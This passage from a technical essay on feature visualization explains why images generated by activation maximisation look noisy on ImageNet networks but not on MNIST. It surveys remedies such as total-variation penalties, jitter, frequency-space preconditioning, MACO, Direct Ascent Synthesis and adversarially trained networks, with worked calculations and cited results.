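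Limiting pixels to the range from 0 to 1 therefore makes these meaningless border weights fully visible, while limiting the image's length leaves them faint. Erhan and colleagues also got worse pictures when they kept pixels between 0 and 1, but their units were not linear, so the worse pictures may have had other causes too.

Even the weight image is not a realistic digit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each weight is the share of 3s with ink at that pixel minus the share of 7s:

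| Pixel | 3s with ink | 7s with ink | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower curve of the 3 | 60% | 5% | 0.55 |
| Stem of the 7 | 10% | 50% | −0.40 |
| Top stroke, shared by both | 70% | 75% | −0.05 |

The picture has a bright lower curve and a dark stem, but the top stroke almost disappears because it does not help tell the digits apart. A person who knows the task can recognise a 3 in it, but no one writes a 3 this way.

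In a linear classifier with ten classes, the gradient of a logit is still a fixed weight image. The gradient of a log-probability is the target's weight image minus an average of all ten, weighted by their current probabilities. This second gradient changes during the search, but it is always a combination of the same ten images. In a deep network, each new input can switch different neurons on or off, so the gradient can contain patterns that were absent a step earlier.

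### Why digits are easier

A weight image can resemble a digit only if examples of that digit overlap well. MNIST digits are centred and roughly the same size, so the average 3 is still readable and a single template can summarise most 3s reasonably well. Dogs in photographs differ in position, pose and colour, so an average of many dog photographs would be a brownish blur and a single template would fail.

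Small networks can also learn templates tied to particular positions. LeNet starts with convolution and pooling but ends in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each remaining position. These layers can learn that a stroke near the top is evidence for one digit and a stroke near the bottom is evidence for another. Inception v3 averages over its final grid before computing the logits, so its last layer cannot weight positions differently.

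The standard for a realistic image is also lower for MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues describe MNIST images as essentially binary, since each pixel is roughly either "ink" or "no ink". Gradient ascent tends to push pixels towards extreme values, which are normal in a digit but look harsh in a photograph. A rough white curve can pass for a 3, but a convincing picture of a dog needs fur, lighting and four legs in plausible positions.

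The number of classes probably matters too, but its effect on the pictures is less clear. If all the other classes have equal logits, a probability of 99.99% requires the target's logit to lead by ln(9 × 9,999) ≈ 11.4 with ten classes and by ln(999 × 9,999) ≈ 16.1 with 1000, so the search has to go somewhat further on ImageNet. Similar classes make this harder. Nguyen and colleagues found lower confidence for evolved images of cats and dogs. They suggested that, because ImageNet has many breeds of each, it was hard to evolve an image that scored high for one breed and low for the others. Alternatively, they suggested, the network was less overfitted to cats and dogs because it had seen more of them in training. Neither explanation implies that having fewer classes makes a picture more realistic.

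### 3,136 values against 3,072

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) compared digits and photographs at almost the same input size. They replaced each MNIST pixel with a 2×2 block of identical pixels, giving 56×56 images with 3,136 values. CIFAR-10 photographs have 32×32 colour pixels, or 3,072 values. Both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much easier to fool with small changes, under both ordinary and adversarial training. Because the input sizes were nearly equal, Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference largely to the greater complexity of the photographs.

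Their theory measures complexity by how thinly a class spreads through the space of all possible images. Let U be the highest density of a class, where 1 is the density of a class spread evenly over the whole space. Suppose that the classifier assigns less than half of that space to the class. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, the theorem states that the probability that a random image of the class is misclassified, or can become so through a change of length ε or less, is at least

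1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%, so almost every image is vulnerable. For U = 1,000, the expression is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any image is vulnerable. MNIST digits are so similar that U is very large, and the theorem therefore allows a classifier to be fairly safe. Shafahi and colleagues argue that CIFAR-10 photographs are more varied, which lowers U. They infer this from the images' structure and the attack results, without measuring U directly.

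They also used enlarged digits to separate the effect of input size from that of content. Enlarging a digit by a factor of b turns each pixel into a b×b block. Copying a change to every pixel of its block multiplies the length of the change by b but leaves the change per pixel the same. They proved that the longest change the best possible classifier can withstand also grows by a factor of b. One direction of the proof uses a classifier that averages each block and then applies the original classifier. Averaging shrinks any change by a factor of at least b, so an attacker needs a change at least b times as long as before. Enlargement therefore does not make digits inherently easier to attack.

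Ordinary training did not provide this protection. Networks trained on enlarged digits were far easier to fool than the network trained on the originals, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. With adversarial training, the change needed to fool the network roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, from 28×28 to 56×56 to 112×112 pixels, as the theorem predicts. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues experimented with enlarged photographs, the dependence on input size persisted under adversarial training and weakened only as that training became stronger. A weakness of the MNIST comparison is that Shafahi and colleagues adapted only the fully connected layer to the larger images, so the convolutional filters covered a smaller part of each digit.

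Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call these findings "not conclusive" because the setting is too simple. Duplicating pixels adds no detail, whereas a higher-resolution photograph contains new textures and edges. The team found that networks became easier to fool as the resolution of real photographs increased. The two studies are compatible because Shafahi and colleagues proved that input size alone need not limit the best possible classifier, while the 2026 experiments measured networks that standard methods and common defences produced.

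The comparison with CIFAR-10 also doesn't separate the effect of colour from that of complexity. Using greyscale photographs of 56×56 pixels would separate the two, because they would have one channel and 3,136 values, just like the enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues measured resistance to attacks, which is only indirect evidence about pictures generated from noise.

### What colour adds

In a greyscale image, gradient ascent can make a pixel too bright or too dark. In a colour image, it can also push the pixel's red, green and blue values apart. For example, raising red and blue by 0.3 and lowering green by 0.3 turns a mid-grey pixel (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into a strong magenta (0.8, 0.2, 0.8).

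Such colours are rare in photographs because the three channels are strongly correlated, since brighter light usually raises all three together. Suppose each channel has variance 1 and each pair of channels has correlation ρ. The variance is then 1 + 2ρ in the direction where all three rise equally, and 1 − ρ in each of two directions that change the balance between them. If ρ were 0.9, for example, these variances would be 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

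| | Shared brightness | Colour balance |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with ρ = 0.9 | 93% | 7% |
| Gradient with independent, equally strong channels | 33% | 67% |

Colour balance accounts for ten times as large a share of the energy in the second row's gradient as in photographs. A trained network's gradient probably has some correlation between colour channels, so the real mismatch may be smaller. One standard remedy re-expresses colours to account for the correlation between channels in photographs.

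The MNIST fooling images have only one channel, so colour cannot explain their noise. It may still make fine patterns worse in colour images. In the brain-response comparison by Bladon and Bent, the odd tint and the fine texture both appeared only in the colour picture.

### Which differences experiments have isolated

MNIST and ImageNet differ in at least six ways that could affect the pictures:

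| Difference | MNIST | ImageNet with Inception v3 | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 784 | 89,401 | enlarged digits and photographs; attacks only |
| Colour channels | 1 | 3 | Bladon and Bent; pictures for one brain region |
| Variety of images | centred strokes | objects in many scenes | Shafahi and colleagues; colour also differed |
| Classes | 10 | 1000 | no direct test |
| Depth | often a few layers | dozens of layers | no matched test |
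| Downsampling | often two steps | five steps | altered pooling and strides in photograph networks; gradients only |

Experiments have isolated the effect of pixel count most clearly. Enlarging an image without adding detail can make a network easier to fool, depending on how the network was trained. Tests with altered pooling and strides have also shown that downsampling adds fine patterns to the gradient, although some of these tests changed both at once. The evidence on colour is direct but comes from a single unusual model.

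Even on MNIST, the effect of depth is hard to separate from other differences. Tanay and Griffin needed a clearly visible change of length 4.6 to make a linear classifier confuse 99% of its 3s and 7s. Schott and colleagues fooled an ordinary convolutional network with a median change of 1.1, which left the digits looking almost identical to the originals. Both classifiers took 28×28 images, so the network's complexity may matter more here than the number of pixels. But the first study used two digits and the second used ten, and their attacks and success rates also differed.

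Variety within a class is even harder to separate from the number of classes. Merging ImageNet's dog breeds into a single class, while keeping the same photographs and network, would reduce the number of classes but also increase the variety within one of them. To change only the number of classes, an experimenter would have to remove whole classes and leave the others unchanged.

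## Penalties, random shifts and optimising in frequency space

The remedies in this section change how the image is optimised, but not the trained network or its input size. Each acts on a particular cause, so applying it also tests whether that cause produces a given fault. A fault that remains needs another explanation. If shifting the image between steps removes a pattern, the pattern depended on how the image lined up with the network's strides.

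### Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels

Neighbouring pixels differ a great deal in static, but most are similar in a photograph. Total variation measures this by adding up the differences across the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, use a version of it as a penalty on the search:

TV(x) = Σ [(x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))²]^(β/2)

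Here v is the row, u is the column, and the sum runs over every pixel and colour channel. With β = 1 this is the standard total variation. In a row of 299 pixels, static that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 has a total variation of 59.6, while a single edge from 0.2 to 0.8 has 0.6.

The exponent β determines how the penalty treats edges. Compare a sharp edge, which rises from 0 to 1 in one step, with a ramp that takes ten steps of 0.1:

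| | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp over ten pixels | 1 | 0.1 |

With β = 1, a sharp edge and a ramp spread over ten pixels get the same penalty. With β = 2, the ramp's penalty is ten times smaller, so the search blurs edges. But when Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph of a spoonbill from the activity of one network layer, β = 1 left isolated spikes, because a sharp change around a few pixels adds little to the total penalty. The spikes disappeared at β = 1.5 and β = 2, though the picture was blurrier. Values of β below 1 match the statistics of real photographs better but make the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on β = 2.

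At β = 2, the penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For a wave with f cycles across N pixels, this sum is 4 sin²(πf/N) times the wave's energy. With N = 299, the factor is about 0.0018 for 2 cycles and 4 for 149 cycles. The penalty is therefore Simonyan and colleagues' λ‖x‖² with each frequency weighted by this factor, so for the same energy it penalises the finest waves more than 2,000 times as heavily as the coarsest.

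Mahendran and Vedaldi treat extreme colours separately. They point out that, in a network without normalisation layers, stretching the range of the pixel values raises the activations by the same factor, so the search always pushes towards stronger colours. They set a hard limit on each pixel's overall intensity. With the limit alone, many pixels ended up at the maximum, so they added a penalty that rises steeply as a pixel becomes more intense. The penalty depends only on the combined strength of red, green and blue, so it doesn't favour any particular hue.

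### Blurring as a penalty

A program can also blur the image after every step. Let X be the strength of one wave in the image, G the gradient's component along that wave, and b the fraction of the wave that one blur keeps. A gradient step followed by a blur gives

b(X + ηG) = X + bηG − (1 − b)X.

The last term shrinks the wave in proportion to its strength, as a penalty on X² would. Since b is smaller for finer waves, blurring acts as a penalty on X² that increases with frequency. *Feature Visualization* also notes this equivalence.

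If the gradient stays constant, the wave stops growing at X = ηG × b/(1 − b), where each blur removes as much as each step adds. The table gives this limit for a 299-pixel row and a mild blur that replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

| Cycles across the image | Fraction that one blur keeps | Limit, in steps' worth of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.96% | 2,264 |
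| 14 | 97.9% | 46 |
| 37 | 85.6% | 6 |
| 75 | 49.7% | 1 |
| 149 | 0.003% | almost 0 |

A coarse wave can accumulate thousands of updates, while a wave with 75 cycles never gets beyond the equivalent of one.

Real edges disappear for the same reason. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of every frequency, lined up so that they all rise at the same place. Blurring and the β = 2 penalty respond to a wave's strength but not its position, so they weaken the fine waves in an edge as much as they weaken the same waves scattered as static. *Feature Visualization* reports a slight improvement from a bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour and so leaves edges mostly intact.

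Suppressing fine detail doesn't give an image a layout either, as the scattered pieces of pepper skin showed. Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with a rule that sets pixels to zero if their values are small or they contribute little to the activation. The rule removes stray fragments, which blurring alone cannot do.

### Moving the image between steps

Random shifts, or jitter, change the objective. Instead of the activation of one image in one position, the search maximises an average over positions:

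x* = argmax E[a(shift(x, τ))],

where τ is a random offset of 0 to T − 1 pixels in each direction and E is the average over all offsets. In practice the program draws one new offset at each step.

In an earlier example, an uneven first layer added 0.01 per step to some pixels and 0.04 to others, so their values differed by 3 after 100 steps. If the image moves by a random number of pixels before each step, a pixel that receives 0.04 at one step may receive 0.01 at the next. Every pixel then gains 0.0225 per step on average. The remaining random differences grow with the square root of the number of steps, so two pixels that would have differed by 3 typically differ by about 0.2.

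Averaging over T offsets cancels a repeating pattern exactly when T is a multiple of the pattern's period. Sixteen offsets remove patterns that repeat every 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels but leave about 64% of a wave that repeats every 32 pixels, which is the period of the last reduction in Inception v3.

Random shifts do not cancel a fine texture that the unit detects. If a channel responds to snake scales anywhere in the image, its response moves with the image, and so does the gradient that strengthens the scales. Random shifts can therefore separate fine patterns caused by the network's grid from those caused by its features, which a blur cannot do.

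Odena and colleagues ran this test with DeepDream. The artefacts were severe when the program always applied the network at the same position, and weaker when the position changed at each step. They compared the pictures by eye and published no measurements. But the network was the same in both runs, so much of the pattern must have depended on how the network was aligned with the image. Max-pooling may explain some of the remaining artefacts, because a pixel that is brighter than its neighbours stays the largest value in its window after most shifts.

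Jitter can even make a picture sharper. When Mahendran and Vedaldi visualised AlexNet's "tree frog" output, jitter made the structures larger and crisper. They explain that heavy downsampling in the early layers makes the backward pass favour some positions in the image, and that the shifts compensate by filling in the positions between them.

*Feature Visualization* combines jitter with other transformations. At each of 2,560 steps, the program:

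- pads the image by 16 pixels;
- shifts it by up to 16 pixels;
- rescales it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05;
- rotates it by up to 5 degrees in either direction;
- shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding.

Scaling and rotation affect fine patterns much more than coarse ones. On a 299-pixel image, a 5% enlargement moves a point at the edge by about 7 pixels, and a 5-degree rotation moves it by about 13. These movements span several periods of a pattern that repeats every two pixels, but less than a tenth of a period of a wave with two cycles across the image. A coarse shape therefore keeps its effect on the unit under changes that remove the effect of a precisely placed fine pattern.

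### Searching over weighted waves

Instead of penalising fine patterns, a program can make them build up more slowly. It stores the image as a list of Fourier coefficients z, one per wave, and computes the pixels from them:

x = F⁻¹(w · z), with w = 1/f.

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves to make an image, and w scales each coefficient by one over its frequency. Average brightness has a frequency of zero, so it needs its own weight. Gradient ascent changes z instead of x.

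If G is the pixel gradient's component along a wave, then a small change in that wave's coefficient changes the activation at a rate of wG. One step adds ηwG to the coefficient, and converting the coefficient back into pixels multiplies it by w again. The wave in the image therefore changes by

ηw²G = ηG/f².

Where the gradient is equally strong, a wave with 100 cycles grows 2,500 times more slowly than a wave with 2 cycles. *Feature Visualization* uses the optimiser Adam, which rescales the steps so that every coefficient changes by roughly the same amount. One factor of w then drops out, and the change in the image falls as 1/f, like the amplitudes in a photograph. For a gradient with a flat spectrum on one 299×299 channel, the difference is large:

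| Search | Change along each wave | Energy beyond 14 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | constant | 99% |
| Weighted waves, plain steps | 1/f² | 0.5% |
| Weighted waves, Adam | about 1/f | 47% |

The improvement comes from the weights. If every w is 1, the formula returns the ordinary pixel gradient, because a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates and plain gradient ascent takes the same path in rotated coordinates. Zhu and Cangelosi write that working with frequencies in itself suppresses fine patterns, but their algorithm as published uses plain gradient steps without weights, so it would follow the same path as a search on pixels. The improvement they report probably comes from the algorithm's random shifts, scaling and rotation, or from a weighting they do not mention.

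The weights do not change which images give the highest activation. No weight is zero, so each image corresponds to exactly one set of coefficients and has the same activation with or without the weights. The weighted and unweighted searches have the same peaks, since wG is zero only where G is zero.

Changing the coordinates changes the steepest direction, the one that raises the activation most for a step of a given length, because length depends on the coordinates. Equally strong changes along a coarse wave and a fine wave have the same length in pixel coordinates, but in the weighted coefficients a change along a wave with 100 cycles is 50 times as long as the same change along a wave with 2 cycles. *Feature Visualization* also shows that measuring a step by its largest change in any single pixel has the opposite effect. The steepest direction then changes every pixel by the same amount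 and contains more fine detail than the ordinary gradient. In optimisation, rescaling a search in this way is called preconditioning.

### Faster search or different pictures?

Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks. They found that gradient descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the slower searches had not yet converged, which supports the first explanation. But the preconditioner also seemed to reduce fine patterns on its own, which suggests that it leads to different peaks.

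The second observation does not settle the question, because slower growth would also leave less fine texture after a limited number of steps. Under a constant gradient, blurring stops a wave from growing past a limit, whereas preconditioning only slows its growth. With Adam, a wave with 100 cycles gains about as much in 2,560 steps as a wave with 2 cycles gains in 51. The starting images may also differ, since random values of z produce noise with a photograph-like spectrum instead of static.

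Preconditioning could also lead to a different peak. If the starting image lies between a smooth peak and a finely textured one, the pixel search may climb the textured peak and stop there, while the weighted search climbs the smooth one. Some searches have no peak. If the activation rises whenever the pixel range stretches, as Mahendran and Vedaldi describe, a search with no limit on that range can continue forever, and the picture depends on the search's path and on when it is stopped.

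Results from newer networks suggest that weighting the search towards coarse waves delays fine patterns but doesn't prevent them. The vision transformer's pictures described earlier had too much fine detail despite this weighting. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) saw no such excess in VGG or LeNet. They suspect that the weights stop working in very deep networks, where high frequencies eventually get through. If the gradient favours the same fine pattern at every step, the pattern still builds up, only more slowly.

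Researchers still use the method. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) describes its frequency weights as lowering the effective learning rate for fine detail. In their work on Stable Diffusion, Szokalski and Modrzejewski scale the gradient by 1/f and add a total-variation penalty, but these measures alone did not keep their searches from collapsing into noise.

### Colours

The Fourier transform treats each colour channel separately, so it doesn't correct unnatural colours. *Feature Visualization* measures how the red, green and blue values vary together in the training photographs, which gives a 3×3 covariance matrix C. A Cholesky decomposition then gives a triangular matrix L with C = LLᵀ. The program stores three independent numbers u for each position and computes the colour as Lu.

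For channels with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between each pair, as in an earlier example, L is:

| | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Blue | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Raising u₁ brightens all three channels almost equally. By the same steps as for the waves, a colour gradient g changes the image by LLᵀg = Cg. For example, the gradient (1, −1, 1) raises red and blue and lowers green, which would turn a grey pixel magenta. Multiplying it by C gives (1.0, 0.8, 1.0), which brightens the pixel and adds only a faint tint.

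With Adam, the three stored numbers change by roughly equal amounts. If these changes are independent, the colours vary as they do in photographs, with about 7% of the energy in the differences between channels. Strong colours remain possible, but the search has to move further to reach them. *Feature Visualization* found that decorrelating both frequencies and colours gave better pictures sooner, though it warns that a fair comparison is difficult because each method needs its own settings. It did not measure the effect of colour separately.

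### MACO: fixing the spectrum

MACO, which Fel and colleagues introduced, replaces the preference for coarse waves with a strict constraint. A Fourier coefficient has a magnitude, the strength of its wave, and a phase, which determines where the wave's crests fall. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over natural photographs, and the search changes only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)).

Here r stands for the fixed magnitudes and φ for the phases. Fel and colleagues chose to vary the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The algorithm, which Fel and colleagues write out in full, works as follows:

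1. Draw every phase at random.
2. Combine the phases with the fixed magnitudes and compute the image.
3. Add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, take a random crop (25% of the image on average) and resize it.
4. Compute the activation and its gradient with respect to the phases, and move the phases in that direction.
5. Add the size of each pixel's gradient to a running map.
6. After 256 steps, return the image and the map.

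The map shows where the search was most active. Fel and colleagues use it to make the other parts of the picture transparent.

The MACO paper compares its method with the weighted Fourier search and a search on pixels, both of which used ten kinds of random transformation. Each method produced 500 pictures for the logits of a ResNet and two vision transformers, ViT and FlexiViT. The paper reports a plausibility score and the FID, and lower is better for both. The plausibility score is the distance from a picture to photographs of its class, measured in the network's internal layers. The FID compares the whole set of pictures with validation photographs, using the last layer of Inception v3.

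| | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| Plausibility, Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| Plausibility, pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID, MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| FID, Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| FID, pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |

MACO had the best score in every column, but its FID was only 2% to 8% lower than the Fourier method's. Two identical sets of images would have an FID of zero. The Fourier search scored only slightly better than the pixel search, and on FlexiViT its FID was slightly worse. The frequency weights seem to add little once a search on these networks uses random transformations.

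Fel and colleagues also tested the pictures on six other classifiers, which assigned the intended class to 48% to 97% of MACO's pictures and 20% to 64% of the Fourier pictures, depending on the pair of networks. Patterns that exploit the peculiarities of one network should transfer badly, so MACO's higher figures suggest that its pictures rely more on features that different networks share.

A second test removed MACO's components one after another. The plausibility scores for FlexiViT in this test are much lower than those above, so they can only be compared with each other.

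| FlexiViT | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.12 |
| without the transparency map | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
| also without crops | 680 | 299 | 8.18 |
| also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier search with transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.22 |
| Fourier search without them | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Without crops or noise, MACO's images still have a photograph's spectrum, but their FID is slightly worse than that of the Fourier search without transformations. Fixing the amount of fine detail evidently does little by itself. Most of the gain in FID comes from the random crops, which require the image to produce a high activation at different positions and sizes.

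A linear approximation helps explain why. When the magnitudes are fixed, a wave can raise the activation by at most its magnitude times the gradient along it. With a flat gradient, each wave can contribute in proportion to 1/f. The number of waves at frequency f grows in proportion to f, so every frequency can contribute the same total. On a 299-pixel grid, about 91% of the achievable rise would therefore come from waves finer than 14 cycles, although they hold only 47% of the energy. The search can still raise the activation mainly by arranging fine waves, even though it cannot strengthen them.

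In both methods, random transformations improved the realism scores and lowered the logit, which fell from 12.4 to 3.22 for the Fourier search. Fel and colleagues conclude that plausible images do not necessarily maximise the logit. This directly supports the argument that a high activation does not require a realistic image.

MACO's pictures also helped people more. In an experiment with 174 participants, each question showed two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and participants had to choose the copy that activated a given output more strongly. Compared with people who saw no visualisation, those who saw MACO pictures without the transparency map had about 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly, and those who saw them with the map had about twice the odds. Pictures from the weighted Fourier search gave no significant advantage.

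Görgün and colleagues found that MACO does not solve repetition. Its constraint may also hide real features. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may need an unnatural spectrum to reveal, for example, that a network relies on a spurious pattern.

The choice of unit can matter as much as the constraint on the image. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to maximise the six neurons that contributed most to a network's prediction for a photograph. ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the resulting pictures to the class it had predicted for the photograph, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activity as a small number of active features, and maximised those features instead. The transformer's figure rose to 99%, while ResNet-50's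 fell to 83%. The image constraint was the same throughout, so the transformer's poor first result came from its neurons being poor targets.

### From coarse to fine

DeepDream works through several image sizes, which programmers call octaves. It runs gradient ascent on a small version of the image, enlarges the result and continues at the next size. With three enlargements by a factor of 1.4, an image might grow from 109 to 299 pixels across. At the smallest size, it can hold only about 54 cycles across its width. A pattern that repeats every two pixels at that size repeats every 5.5 pixels in the final picture. The artefacts from different sizes therefore have different periods and do not reinforce one another. Odena and colleagues list multiple scales and jitter among the ways DeepDream cancels artefacts.

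Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimise all the sizes at once. Their image is a sum of components that range from a single coloured pixel to a full 224×224 grid:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(P_r)).

P_r is the component with r×r pixels. Resizing stretches each component to full size, and the tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. CLIP converts the image and a written target description into lists of numbers, and the search makes the two lists as similar as possible. The search runs for 100 steps, with random noise and random shifts of up to 56 pixels. It averages the gradients of three CLIP networks, though one is usually enough.

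The results include recognisable volcanoes, city skylines and flags. Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search. Optimising pixels directly gave noise. Using random changes to the image and several CLIP networks, but not the components, gave a picture with some structure that was not coherent. The full method gave a natural-looking picture. They show example pictures for this comparison but no scores, and they report that quality varies between runs and descriptions.

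They say they lack a complete theory of why the method works, but a rough calculation suggests that much of it is preconditioning. Each value in P_r controls a block of (224/r)² pixels, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients over that block. An update to P_r therefore changes smooth patterns (224/r)² times as much as the same update on pixels would. A wave with f cycles fits only into components at least 2f pixels wide. Adding up the factors for all widths from 2f to 224 gives about

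224²/(2f) − 224,

which is 12,320 for 2 cycles, 1,568 for 14 cycles and 27 for 100. Except near the finest waves, this falls roughly as 1/f. A gradient with a flat spectrum would then produce amplitudes like those of a photograph, and Fort and Whitaker did measure a power spectrum that falls as 1/f². The calculation ignores the tanh function and assumes that the sum includes every width from 1 to 224.

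The components do not exclude any image, because the 224×224 component alone can produce every possible picture. The noisy images still score highly, but the search does not reach them in 100 steps.

Repetition again needed a different remedy. To stop several images from appearing on top of one another, Fort and Whitaker steered the search away from the description "multiple exposure" and, for the flags, also towards "cohesive single subject". This change to the objective fits the view that repeated parts come from what the search maximises rather than from the spectrum. The results may not carry over to a classifier such as Inception v3, because the remedy relies on CLIP's ability to score an image against a text description, which ImageNet classifiers lack.

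### Input size after these remedies

Direct Ascent Synthesis weakens the case that the number of input values itself makes the pictures unrealistic. CLIP receives 150,528 values in both the noisy and the coherent version. The coherent version has more numbers to adjust, about 11.3 million if it uses every width from 1 to 224. The pictures improve because the search divides its changes differently between coarse and fine waves.

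The results from Fel and colleagues are also evidence against input size being the only explanation. VGG and standard vision transformers usually take images of the same size, 224×224 pixels, but the weighted search produced too much fine detail only for the transformer.

Input size still affects how much correction a search needs, because a larger grid has room for many more fine waves.

Fort and Whitaker's components would allow a direct test of input size. An experimenter could run the search on Inception v3 with every component fixed at zero except the 28×28 one. The network would still receive 268,203 values, but the search could adjust only 2,352, three times as many as in an MNIST digit. If the pictures became realistic, the number of adjustable values would be a major cause of the failure. They would more likely be smooth but still unrealistic, like many of the evolved patterns that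 fooled AlexNet.

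## Networks trained to resist small input changes

Penalties, random shifts and frequency weights leave the trained network unchanged. An experimenter can instead retrain the network and keep plain gradient ascent. If the new network has the same layers and takes images of the same size, any improvement in the pictures must come from its weights.

### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify photographs correctly even after an attack has altered them slightly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the goal as

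min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here θ denotes the weights, x a training photograph with label y, and L the usual loss, −log p(y | x). The attack adds a change δ of length at most ε to the pixels, and E is the average over the training set. For each batch of photographs, the program takes a few steps of gradient ascent on the pixels to find a δ that raises the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs.

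A linear approximation shows what this training penalises:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x).

The right-hand side is largest when δ points along the gradient and has the full length ε, which adds ε‖∇L(x)‖. So for small ε, adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the length of the input gradient.

Some attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead of the total length of the change. The penalty is then ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. In the earlier example of one pixel enlarged to four copies, this penalty is 3.5 times as high for the rough weights as for the smooth ones.

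Tsipras and colleagues tried such an attack on a linear classifier that tells 5s from 7s, with shifts of up to 0.2 per pixel. Giving a pixel more weight lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the pixel's average agreement with the label, but also adds to the penalty. If 70% of 5s and 10% of 7s have ink at some pixel, and the two classes are equally common and labelled +1 and −1, the agreement is (0.7 − 0.1)/2 = 0.3. This is above 0.2, so the pixel is worth using. A border pixel with ink in 1% of 5s and no 7s has an agreement of only 0.005, well below 0.2. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose agreement was below a threshold, while the ordinary one used even pixels that barely agreed with the label.

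### Gradients of ordinary and robust networks

Researchers call a network robust if it still classifies well under attack. Tsipras and colleagues compared the loss gradients of ordinary and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, using one architecture per dataset. Without any smoothing, the ordinary networks' gradients looked very noisy, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would notice.

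In the MNIST panels, the ordinary digit network had a noisy gradient even though its input was only 784 grey values. Adversarial training produced a much cleaner gradient with the same input size.

They also followed the loss gradient from test images much further than the training attacks had. On Restricted ImageNet, the total change could reach a length of 40, compared with 1 in training. The images from robust networks often looked like members of another class, whereas those from ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the original.

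### Pictures without a regulariser

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues ran activation maximisation on units in the layer just before the class scores, using ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50. They started from random noise or photographs and took 200 steps, with no penalty, blurring or random shifts.

Visualisations of the ordinary network often resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns. The robust network produced recognisable features, and a given unit produced the same feature from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also contained that feature, so it was not just a product of the search. Engstrom and colleagues also used random shifts and rotations to visualise an ordinary VGG16. This gave better pictures than using no regularisation, but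 they were much less recognisable than the robust network's.

In another experiment, the researchers altered one photograph to make the activity it produced in the same layer match that of a different photograph. In the ordinary network, a small change to the image was enough to bring the activity close to the target. The robust network's activity did not come close until the change was far larger than any used in training. A search on a robust network is therefore less likely to reach its target while the picture still looks like static.

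In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximised class scores instead of hidden units. They trained ResNet-50 on 224×224 images, which have 150,528 values each, with attacks of length 3 for ImageNet and 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet. A change of length 3 spread over all the values has a root-mean-square size of 3/√150,528 = 0.0077, or about 0.8% of the range from black to white. Training against changes this small was enough for gradient ascent to produce recognisable animals and objects.

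Each of these searches started from a blurry image rather than from noise. To make this seed, the researchers fitted a multivariate normal distribution to shrunken training photographs of the class, drew an image from it and enlarged it. Gradient ascent then took 60 steps and could move the image a distance of at most 40 from the seed, a root-mean-square change of about 10% of the pixel-value range, so some of the final colour and layout came from the seed. Engstrom and colleagues' pictures, which started from noise, are therefore cleaner evidence about the network.

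Santurkar and colleagues scored their pictures with two standard measures, the Inception Score and the FID. The Inception Score is high when an Inception classifier assigns each picture confidently to a class and the set covers many classes. On ImageNet, it was 259 for the robust classifier's pictures, 233 for those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. But the FID, for which lower is better, was 36.0 for the robust classifier and 7.4 for BigGAN. They point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the Inception Score probably overstates the pictures' realism.

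### Same layers, same input size

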